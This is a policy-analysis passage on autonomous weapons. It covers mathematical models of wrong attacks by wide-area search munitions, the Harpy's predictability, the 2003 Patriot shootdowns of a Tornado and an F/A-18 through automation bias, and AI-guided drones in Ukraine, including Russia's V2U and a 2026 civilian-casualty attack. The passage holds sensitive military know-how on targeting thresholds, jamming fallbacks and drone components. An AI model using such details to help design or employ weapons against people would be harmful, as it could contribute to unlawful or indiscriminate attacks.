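The seeker is equally accurate in all three rows. When there are a tenth as many tanks, most attacks are on bulldozers, because the number of bulldozers stays the same and the munition is less likely to encounter a tank first. A test that measures only how often a seeker mistakes a bulldozer for a tank would not show this effect.

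The table also shows that limiting the search area makes the result less sensitive to bad or outdated intelligence. Over 50 square kilometres, the chance of a wrong attack stays below 5 per cent however few tanks there are, because it can never exceed a × A. Over 1,000 square kilometres, being badly wrong about where the enemy is raises that chance from 11 to as much as 63 per cent. A smaller area does not improve the share of attacks that are correct.

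An aircraft that carries several missiles can attack more than once. At the same rates, and with enough missiles, it would make an average of one wrong attack and eight correct ones over 1,000 square kilometres, and five wrong attacks over 5,000. The number of wrong attacks rises in proportion to the area until the missiles run out. *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (Kish, 2005), a doctoral thesis that Jacques supervised, gives the chance of at least one wrong attack by an aircraft with unlimited missiles. Over 1,000 square kilometres in this example, it is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the single-shot munition. With only four missiles, the aircraft would make no more than 0.44 wrong attacks on average, however far it flew.

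### Why armed forces may accept some wrong attacks

Horowitz expected armed forces to avoid unreliable munitions, and Jacques's work gives some support to that view. A munition that attacks a bulldozer by mistake can no longer destroy a tank. Jacques calculated the chance of destroying a lone target hidden in 50 square kilometres, with a seeker that recognises it 80 per cent of the time and a warhead that destroys it 80 per cent of the time. He found that the chance of success falls rapidly once the rate of mistaken attacks exceeds 0.01 per square kilometre. His formula gives a chance of about 50 per cent at that rate and about 13 per cent at ten times that rate, which would give an armed force good reason to reject the weapon with the higher rate.

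This incentive weakens as the error rate falls. By the same formula, cutting the rate from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the danger to bulldozer drivers by a factor of about ten, but raises the chance of destroying the target only from 50 to 62 per cent. A commander interested only in the target might not think the improvement worth much money. Military efficiency gives armed forces a reason to remove the worst error rates, but it does not bring the rate down to whatever level the people on the ground would accept.

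Kish studied the trade-off between hitting more targets and making fewer mistakes. He begins with the concern that such a weapon might one day destroy a school bus, and points out that people provide additional checks in manned systems. The weapon in his model attacks an object only if it resembles a target closely enough to meet a set threshold. With a lower threshold, the weapon attacks more real targets but also more false ones. On one curve in his model, a seeker that recognises 80 per cent of real targets mistakes about 4 per cent of false targets for real ones. If its designers lower the threshold so that it recognises 95 per cent of real targets, it mistakes about 16 per cent of false targets for real ones.

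Sometimes no threshold can meet a commander's requirements. In a hypothetical example from Kish, a commander wants a better than even chance of attacking one important target and a less than 30 per cent chance of attacking anything else. The search begins in an area with four false targets per square kilometre. Kish's calculations show that the weapon cannot meet both conditions, and that five warheads give almost the same results as an unlimited number. The commander has to accept more risk or a lower chance of success.

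Kish also let the threshold vary during the flight. For a single-shot munition with no limit on wrong attacks, the policy that gives the best chance of attacking the target is to start cautiously and become steadily less selective. Near the end of the flight, this policy has the munition treat every object it meets as a target, because an unused warhead has no value. Kish calls this a "go for broke" tactic. With unlimited warheads and no limit on wrong attacks, the best policy is to attack everything from the start.

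These mathematical results about an optimum show that duration can affect a weapon's rule for attacking as well as its user's knowledge. They aren't evidence that any real weapon works this way, but a munition with such a schedule might ignore a bus in its fifth minute and attack the same bus in its thirtieth. A mine's pressure plate doesn't behave like this. Designers can prevent this behaviour in a munition by fixing the threshold or by putting a firm limit on the chance of a wrong attack, as Kish does in the rest of his analysis.

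### Errors that every copy shares

The worked example's most important omission is that copies of the same munition tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an army sends out 100 munitions, each to search a different 50 square kilometres. If their errors are independent, about four will attack wrongly, and more than ten wrong attacks would be very unlikely.

Suppose instead that the software handles bulldozers perfectly but always mistakes one model of tractor for a tank. Farmers use that tractor in only one region out of ten, where there is one such tractor per hundred square kilometres. Averaged over the ten regions, the rate of wrong attacks is still 0.001. None of the 100 munitions attacks wrongly in the other nine regions, but in the tenth the rate is 0.01 and about 33 of them do. Trials in any of the nine regions would not have revealed the fault, and an average over all ten would have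 hidden how often it causes wrong attacks in the tenth.

Jacques analyses a milder form of this problem. In his example, an area contains three kinds of false target. A seeker misreads the first kind 5 per cent of the time, the second 10 per cent and the third 20 per cent. The three kinds make up 60, 10 and 30 per cent of the false targets, so the seeker misreads 10 per cent of them on average. But if one munition has already misread an object, that object is more likely to be of the third kind, and the chance that a second munition will misread it too rises to 14.5 per cent.

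One safeguard that Air Force researchers found promising is to let a munition attack only if another confirms the target. *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, a thesis from the Air Force Institute of Technology, found that such cooperation significantly reduced and stabilised the rate of wrong attacks. In Jacques's simulations, requiring confirmation raised the chance of success from 20 to 49 per cent where false attacks would otherwise be common. Where they were already rare, it lowered the chance from 72 to 70 per cent, because the munitions also reject more real targets when two must agree.

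Those simulations assumed that the two munitions make independent errors. With a 10 per cent error rate, both would then misread the same object 1 per cent of the time. With Jacques's three kinds of false target, the figure is 1.45 per cent. If the two run the same software, see the object from the same side and always make the same mistake, it is the full 10 per cent, and the second munition's check does nothing to reduce errors. Jacques recommends sending munitions in from different directions or along spaced parallel paths, so that they see each object from different angles. That would help with a confusing shadow, but much less with a tractor that resembles a tank from every side.

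The model also places objects at random, but vehicles gather on roads and in towns, so a search area that includes the edge of a town may contain many more false targets than the average. Kish assumes that all targets and false targets stay still, and the model measures exposure by area alone. But a loitering munition may circle over the same ground for hours and encounter vehicles that arrive during that time.

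### Whether the Harpy is predictable

Harpy's target profile is narrower than that of a munition that searches for vehicles, because few objects emit the signals of a particular kind of radar. Its rate of wrong attacks may well be low, although a neutral country's radar of the same type could match the profile. Israel has sold Harpy to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. In 2015, Harpy was the only operational loitering munition that Scharre and Horowitz could find.

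*Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) includes Harpy-class munitions among fielded weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) notes that it is unclear whether any armed force has used the Harpy in this mode. The disagreement about the Harpy's predictability is therefore more about its design than about any record of its use.

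Horowitz's point about the Harpy's simple algorithm concerns technical predictability. It is compatible with a claim about operational predictability by Bode and Watts, two scholars of international relations. They argue that sensor-based targeting on mobile weapons with growing range and flight time appears to have made it harder to predict "where, when, and against whom" an attack will take place. Human control over particular attacks may then be more nominal than real.

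Bode and Watts collected evidence on a much broader group of weapons. They catalogued 24 types of loitering munition, which at least 16 states had acquired, and studied how armed forces used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers advertise most of these munitions as requiring an operator to authorise each strike and allowing the operator to cancel it if conditions change. If that is how soldiers use them, they have almost no duration, even if they circle for hours. Bode and Watts accept that such weapons are not clearly autonomous.

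Bode and Watts are concerned that an operator's approval may involve less and less judgement as these weapons do more of the work of finding and recognising targets. They argue in a shorter article for the ICRC's blog (2023) that this sets problematic precedents for human control over the use of force. The worry is reasonable but hard to confirm from public sources. Bode and Watts acknowledge that a lack of data fundamentally limits what outsiders can know about the quality of an operator's control, and they ask governments to release more detail, including about operator training. Comparing the HARM with the Harpy gives better evidence for the effect of duration and area, because the two weapons' tasks hardly differ and the comparison doesn't depend on knowing an operator's state of mind.

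In Horowitz's example of a radar on a school roof, the Harpy would have identified its target correctly, because an enemy air-defence radar is a military objective wherever it stands. The objection is that the attack would harm the children below. The law of war prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but the Harpy's sensor detects only radar emissions, so it gives no information about who is in the building.

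The formula for wrong attacks would count the strike on the school as a success. Suppose, in the earlier example, that one real target in twenty stands beside a school, hospital or home where an attack would cause excessive harm. Over 1,000 square kilometres, the chance of an attack that should not have happened then rises from 11.1 to 15.6 per cent. Even a seeker that never mistook a bulldozer for a tank would leave a 5 per cent chance of such an attack. Better recognition of radars or tanks would not reduce that chance, because the missing information is about the target's surroundings.

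The Harpy's simple targeting rule helps with this to some extent, because its user can work out what to check before launch. The user needs to know which radars of the relevant type might transmit in the area during the flight, and what is next to each one. If the enemy has six fixed radar sites, the user may be able to examine all of them and then keep a Harpy overhead in case a radar is switched on. The launch could then be about as predictable as an attack on a target whose location is known.

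The effects of a strike on a mobile radar are harder to predict, because the crew can drive the radar into a schoolyard after the user has checked its surroundings. Searching munitions are most useful when the user does not know where the targets are, but then the user cannot examine the targets' surroundings in advance.

*Increasing Complexity* (2023), a paper from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why people found older weapons with autonomous functions, such as guns that shoot down incoming projectiles, easier to control. The user knew roughly where the weapon would strike, was present to notice changes and switch it off, and could understand its simple target profile. A Harpy that searches by itself also has a simple target profile, but its user is not present and knows much less about where it will strike.

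Bode and Watts recommend limiting the duration and area of use, banning the use of autonomous loitering munitions in populated areas, and restricting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature. The target restriction would rule out attacks on bridges and houses, but it would not protect the school, because a military radar is a military objective by nature. Only the limits on where and for how long the weapon may search could protect the school.

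## Patriot in 2003: a supervised battery that shot down friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days and killed all three men aboard them. This happened even though the crew of a Patriot battery sit beside their weapon, know where it is and can switch it off, whereas the Harpy attacks far from the people who launched it. PAX gave much the same conditions as reasons why people could control older autonomous weapons. The battery also stays in one place while it operates, and in Iraq it had the narrow task of defending against two kinds of missile.

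### How a battery classifies and fires

A typical Patriot battery has a radar, a control station, several launchers and support vehicles, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. The radar tracks an object, and a computer compares its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria for each class of target. The battery also sends a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. According to MIT Technology Review, the computers' conclusions appear as icons on a screen in the control station. Operators see the class that the computer has assigned, not an image of the object.

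In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of contact with the Patriot system, much of it as an engineering psychologist for the US Army. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only after an operator authorises the attack, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. Only the automatic mode makes Patriot an autonomous weapon as defined here.

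Hawley mainly criticizes the automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement. The Army adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, which it deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where many more objects fly and the computer is more likely to misclassify one.

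When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. Crews turned it on in the 1991 Gulf War to intercept Iraqi Scuds, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. He thinks the Army came to rely too heavily on the automatic mode because it was satisfied with how Patriot had performed in the war.

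### The Tornado

In 2003 the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars as the HARM does, but they had no orders to shoot down aircraft.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it. Both crew members died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

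According to the British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and the inquiry found that they had complied with their rules of engagement.

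The Tornado matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it started its descent. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although IFF equipment without power could not have answered in either code.

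The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that having one would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry says they had about one minute, and that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007) gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army fitted the system to its users. The figures may refer to different stages of the engagement. The inquiry had witness statements and information from the American investigators, which is some reason to prefer its figure for the whole decision.

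Whichever figure is correct, a person approved the shot. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, says the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, which required human approval for each engagement. The attack on the Tornado was therefore not autonomous in the strict sense, but it is evidence that approval gives little protection when the person approving has no good way to check the computer's output.

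### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare for an attack, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order had the same effect as an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

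The newest Patriot missile switches on its own seeker as it approaches its target. According to Hawley, the seeker found no ballistic missile, because none existed, and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. Scharre considers this explanation possible but says the reason remained unclear to Army investigators. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*).

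This attack was autonomous, since nobody chose the F/A-18 as a target or meant to fire. The standby order had limited the duration of the threat, because the launchers could fire only in the periods after an alarm. This limit failed because the fault that created the false target also triggered the alarm.

In a third incident, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, destroying the radar but killing nobody.

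### How rare the errors were

During the 30 days of the campaign, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused any damage or loss of life to coalition forces. Over the same period, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights over or near some 60 batteries. The error rate depends heavily on which of these numbers is the denominator:

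| Denominator | Number | Wrong shots | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US batteries | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 2 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Occasions when a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft | Millions | 2 | Around 1 in a million |

Hawley reports that the Army considered the first of these rates unacceptable. The other two would look excellent for most classifiers. The three rates differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had hit them all, the same two errors would have been only 0.2 per cent of engagements. The share of attacks that are mistaken depends on how many real targets there are, as it does with munitions that search for tanks.

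Anti-radiation missiles are the extreme case. Hawley counts 11 American engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so no American battery fired at a real anti-radiation missile. A crew used the self-defence rule only once, and that engagement killed two allies.

Trials might easily have missed errors this rare. If one friendly flight in 20,500 leads to a wrong shot, a trial with 1,000 flights has about a 95 per cent chance of producing no wrong shots. Testers would need about 61,000 flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The estimated rate rests on only two events, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

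But the Army already had warnings. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown the computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and training did not teach operators about it. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

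Both Scharre and Hawley describe the shootings as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts affect one another too quickly for people to intervene. The term fits the F/A-18 shooting, where radar interference, an ambiguous order and a missile's seeker combined in a way that nobody seems to have foreseen. Nobody could have predicted the particular Tornado shooting either, but the term fits it less well because the Army knew about the misclassification and the poor IFF performance before the war and could have done more about both.

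A Patriot battery encounters new possible false targets for as long as it operates, because the aircraft passing through its airspace change constantly. Confining it to a clear war zone doesn't prevent this, although Horowitz thought that a platform confined in that way need not be a problem. At the 2003 rate per flight, there would be one wrong shot every 15 days on average in traffic as heavy as in that war, but less than one every five years with ten friendly flights a day. The effect of duration therefore depends on the amount of traffic. The Tornado was shot down early in the war, which shows that a battery in crowded airspace can make a fatal mistake after operating only briefly.

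### Why the crews did not catch the errors

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked for a study of operators' vigilance. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley later identified automation bias, which is unwarranted reliance on an automated system, as a cause of the shootings. This bias leads people to monitor the system less carefully and accept its recommendations without enough thought.

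People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and when something goes wrong they need time to work out what is happening. The Army had made this harder by teaching crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Its board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising rote drills over judgement. Inexperienced soldiers often held key positions. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

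As with two munitions that check each other's targets, human operators' checks help only if their errors are partly independent of the computer's. Suppose the computer wrongly labels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, or about four in 41,000 flights. Operators who catch nine in ten of these errors would reduce the expected number of wrong shots from about four to 0.4, while operators who accept every label would prevent none. These figures are invented, but the Tornado's crew died in a situation close to the second case. The Patriot operators relied on a display that showed the computer's classification, and the missing IFF reply seemed to confirm it.

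It would be unfair to blame mostly the operators. The British inquiry found that they were fully trained, but that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Hawley argues that designers gave people whatever tasks the computer could not handle, without establishing whether people could do them. Requiring a person to be in control does not solve this problem by itself. American air-defence systems had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody has clearly defined. In practice, he writes, it could mean little more than having someone at the console.

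The Army's board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. The ability to abort is useful only if someone realises in the short time before impact that the target is wrong, and he doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

### Damage before a person regains control

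Scharre proposes a measure of risk that accounts for this delay. An autonomous weapon's "damage potential" is the harm it could do after it begins to fail and before someone can correct it. This depends on how destructive each attack is, how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it has, how far it can reach and how long a person takes to stop it.

For example, a system that fires every 10 seconds and takes 30 seconds to stop can make three wrong attacks. If nobody can stop it, it may continue until it runs out of targets or ammunition. Scharre also adds up the damage potential of all identical units operating at the same time, because they are likely to share any software fault. Sixty such systems could make up to 180 wrong attacks, but only if all 60 failed together and each had three objects within reach that it could mistake for targets.

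The 2003 losses were far below any such limit. Each incident involved one aircraft, and Scharre attributes this to the human operators, who regained control before one mistake led to others. He argues that a fully autonomous Patriot might have repeated the Tornado error many times, since other aircraft with failed IFF equipment could have matched the same broad criteria. This is plausible, given that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. He thinks the conditions behind the F/A-18 loss, however, were too unusual to recur easily.

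Scharre's damage potential measures how many attacks follow a failure, not how likely the failure is. A low damage potential would not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the first shot at each aircraft destroyed it. Supervision can limit how many people a fault kills without preventing the first deaths.

An operator may be able to switch off one battery in seconds, but correcting a problem across all of them can take longer. The standby order was meant to prevent further mistakes by any battery, but it failed on 2 April. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, then forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for batteries to obtain such permission, so the order largely ended Patriot's role in the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the decision did the coalition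 no harm.

### Guns with a shorter reach

Close-in guns such as the American Phalanx, which Horowitz counts as having human-supervised autonomy, raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In automatic mode, such a gun reacts so quickly that its operator has little chance of preventing a mistaken first burst. But its range is much shorter than Patriot's, which reduces the risk of mistakes that a supervisor may be too slow to prevent, because fewer friendly aircraft by far come within range and a ship's crew can more easily warn them to stay clear.

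The US Army designed its counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, C-RAM, after the Patriot shootings. It defends bases, often airfields with many friendly aircraft overhead. According to Scharre, it automatically marks a sector around each friendly aircraft into which it will not fire. A person must then confirm that each target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. C-RAM shows that some very fast engagements still leave time for human approval, though a crew that approved every target without checking would add no more protection than the Patriot crew did.

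Scharre notes that people are usually on the same ship or base as defensive weapons of this kind and can physically disable them if the software stops responding. A remote supervisor would depend on a communications link that could fail at the same time as the weapon.

### Better identification or less automation

A defender of Patriot could argue, with good evidence, that the fault lay in identification and training, and that removing automation would have been the wrong remedy. The British inquiry concluded that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the attack on the Tornado. Automation also helped stop nine ballistic missiles that might have killed many more than the three people Patriot killed, and commanders had feared that some would carry chemical warheads. Hawley himself supports a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, in which operators who tried to approve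 every step would be overwhelmed.

The Defense Science Board accepted only part of this argument. It called for better IFF, better links between air-defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. But it also thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for a war with so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support them.

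The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check after take-off. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that the recommendations were being implemented. After the shootdowns, the US Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, and began to train crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teach them how to question the computer's classification.

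In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software and a new centre at battalion headquarters, where a larger team would oversee firing decisions. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, reports that simulated attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had completed their scheduled training but had not reached the required level of performance.

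Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootings. Hawley disagreed a year later, writing that training had not become substantially longer, that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley worked directly on these tests and on the Army's response, so his account deserves more weight.

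Better identification makes friendly aircraft less likely to look like targets, and better training makes crews more likely to notice when one does, but neither gives them more time. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots. That arrangement protects friendly aircraft best when a crew has time to ask for approval, and a ballistic missile often leaves too little time.

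## AI-guided drones in the war in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine now use cheap computers to do part of the pilot's work on small attack drones, though the aircraft have changed little. Many of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers by live video and crashes into a target. If jamming breaks the radio link, the pilot usually loses the drone. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, according to Kateryna Bondar's CSIS study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

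A drone that can finish an attack by itself is much harder to stop in this way. The software may fly only the last stretch towards a target the pilot has locked onto, it may resume a chosen attack after jamming, or it may search an area and select a target from the camera image.

### The pilot locks a target

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module that costs about $50 to $100, contains a camera and a small computer, and fits in place of an ordinary FPV drone's front camera. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck and the module took over the flying. One algorithm tracked the truck, another controlled the drone, and a neural network kept refining the truck's outline. VGI-9, which manufacturers described as one of the most widely used systems of this kind, works in much the same way.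 Its pilot can still make small corrections if the link to the drone holds.

In each new image, the software now locates the object that the pilot marked. The pilot still judges whether the object is a lawful target, and can see what is near it. Because a person selected the target, the attack is not autonomous as this report defines the term.

The pilot can foresee what the drone will strike as long as the scene doesn't change during the final approach. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36. In that time, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can drive 600 metres, perhaps into a queue of cars at a checkpoint. Bondar reports that the range of target recognition has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. A longer range keeps the drone clear of more jammers, but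 it also leaves more time for the scene to change.

Tracking can also fail. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris.

### What hit rates measure

Bondar's interviews give the following success rates. The last column is simply one divided by the rate.

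| Type of mission | Missions that succeed | Drones per success, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Most small, cheap FPV drones | 10–15% | About 7 to 10 |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.3 to 1.4 |

Her summary gives a slightly wider range for the success rate without guidance, 10 to 20 per cent. She also writes that one or two guided drones can often do what once took eight or nine, which fits the table. Much of the gain comes from making an average pilot as good as an expert. The success rate with guidance is only about 1.4 to 2.7 times that of the best pilots without it.

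These figures are estimates from soldiers and companies, some of which sell the technology, not results from a controlled trial. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War. The manufacturer said it worked only moderately well on the small drones used at the front, which had trouble following moving targets. Nobody seems to have published comparable hit rates for 2026.

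A hit rate measures how often a drone reaches the object that someone marked, whether or not that object was a lawful target, so it does not measure discrimination. Suppose pilots mark a civilian vehicle by mistake in 5 per cent of attacks. With a hit rate of 15 per cent, 100 drones will strike an average of 0.75 civilian vehicles. With a hit rate of 75 per cent, they will strike an average of 3.75. The share of hits that are wrong is 5 per cent in both cases, but the same number of drones strikes five times as many civilian vehicles at the higher hit rate.

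An army might send fewer drones if each is more likely to hit, so the harm might not increase. Better guidance could also reduce the number of warheads that explode in the wrong place, which would matter a great deal in a town. A hit rate doesn't measure this either, because a drone that crashes in an empty field and one that crashes into a house both count as misses.

### Resuming an attack after jamming

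Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones can continue towards a locked target after the operator loses control (UNIAN, *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль*, 2026). He said that operators often lose the signal before impact, partly because of Russian jamming and partly because of the drones' design. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break that link even without jamming.

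A person has still chosen the target, but once the link fails, nobody can call off the attack if a child cycles into view. The software may also have to find the target again after losing sight of it, which UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* calls automatic target reacquisition. If a van passes behind some trees, the software has to determine whether the van that comes out is the same one. Confusing two trucks in a military convoy would not harm civilians, but confusing two vans on an ordinary road might. The operator can foresee the place and the intended target, but not what enters the scene after the link fails.

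Some fallbacks leave the choice of target to the pilot. VGI-9 has a cruise-control mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed zone. The pilot can take over again on the far side and look for a target.

In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones smuggled close to them in trucks, and claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. According to Ukraine, some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. If this account is accurate, planners chose the bases and the kind of target in advance, but the final detection was automatic. The risk to civilians was probably low because a military airfield contains few civilian objects that resemble a bomber, but it would be much higher if drones used the same fallback over a motorway.

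### Searching an area and selecting a target

When a drone searches by itself, its software determines whether a target is present and which object to attack. The Harpy does this with radar signals, but these drones use a target profile that consists of patterns in an image. The operator can foresee the area and the classes of object the software should recognise, but not the particular object or its surroundings.

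Russia's V2U loitering munition is the best-known example. Ukrainian military intelligence first spotted it at an event in Kazan in September 2024, and its first known combat use was in the Sumy region in February 2025. In mid-May 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, estimated that Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day. These details come from Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

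Investigators found that the V2U contained a high-quality camera, a 128-gigabyte drive, a laser sensor and a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run image-recognition software. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, and suggests that it navigates by comparing the ground with stored images. But a person can also fly it over a mobile network, so someone who sees one dive cannot tell whether a pilot or the software selected the target.

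The worst incident that Beskrestnov reported was in May 2025. He said that seven V2Us circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then attacked vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. Long War Journal treats the report cautiously. If the targets were civilian and the drones did select them, the software may have been unable to tell military from civilian targets, or its developers may have included civilian vehicles in the target profile because soldiers often drive them. Better training images would help with the first problem but not the second.

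The evidence is stronger for an attack in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station, hit the wall of a nearby building and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* summarises a *New York Times* investigation in which Ukrainian commanders and drone experts concluded that operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, where its software selected the exact target, probably propane tanks.

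Journalists saw two other drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and both contained Jetson Orin computers. Ukrainian specialists also noted that the drones had no antennas for remote control. A drone can follow a programmed route without an antenna, so this alone would not prove that the software selected targets. The more important evidence was an unencrypted module containing code and images of terrain. Experts who examined the module said the system had learned to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

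Bondar said that if the findings are confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of AI guidance. If people had already chosen the petrol station, Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) is misleading in describing the drone as fully autonomous. Those people would have given the software a small area to search and could have foreseen that civilians would be there.

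In this attack, the software probably identified its target correctly. If the investigators are right, Russian developers had trained it to find propane tanks, and the drone found them and narrowly missed. Rzeczpospolita reports that, according to local services, such drones had attacked petrol stations and fuel dispensers as well as military sites. A propane tank at a petrol station is normally a civilian object, so more accurate recognition would have made the attack more precise but not lawful.

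Russia had put the new system on the Molniya, a mass-produced drone, as well as the V2U. It is hard to tell from a drone's onboard computer what the drone uses it for, because the same computer could run software for navigation, for tracking a locked target or for selecting one. UNITED24 Media reports that a Russian Geran-2 contained a Jetson computer, but says only that it is believed to support target recognition. Tom's Hardware cites a Ukrainian general who listed the parts in another drone, the MS001, and claimed that it identifies targets by itself. Investigators could read the Russian code because it was unencrypted. Ukrainian companies encrypt theirs, according to Bondar, so outsiders would learn less from a wrecked Ukrainian drone.

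It is harder to establish how autonomous Ukraine's drones are. In March 2025, Bondar wrote that fully autonomous systems were not yet present on the battlefield, and in June the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. By May 2026, however, a weapons expert at Janes was saying that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a general area more than 100 miles away, and that AI would then direct them on to Russian military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

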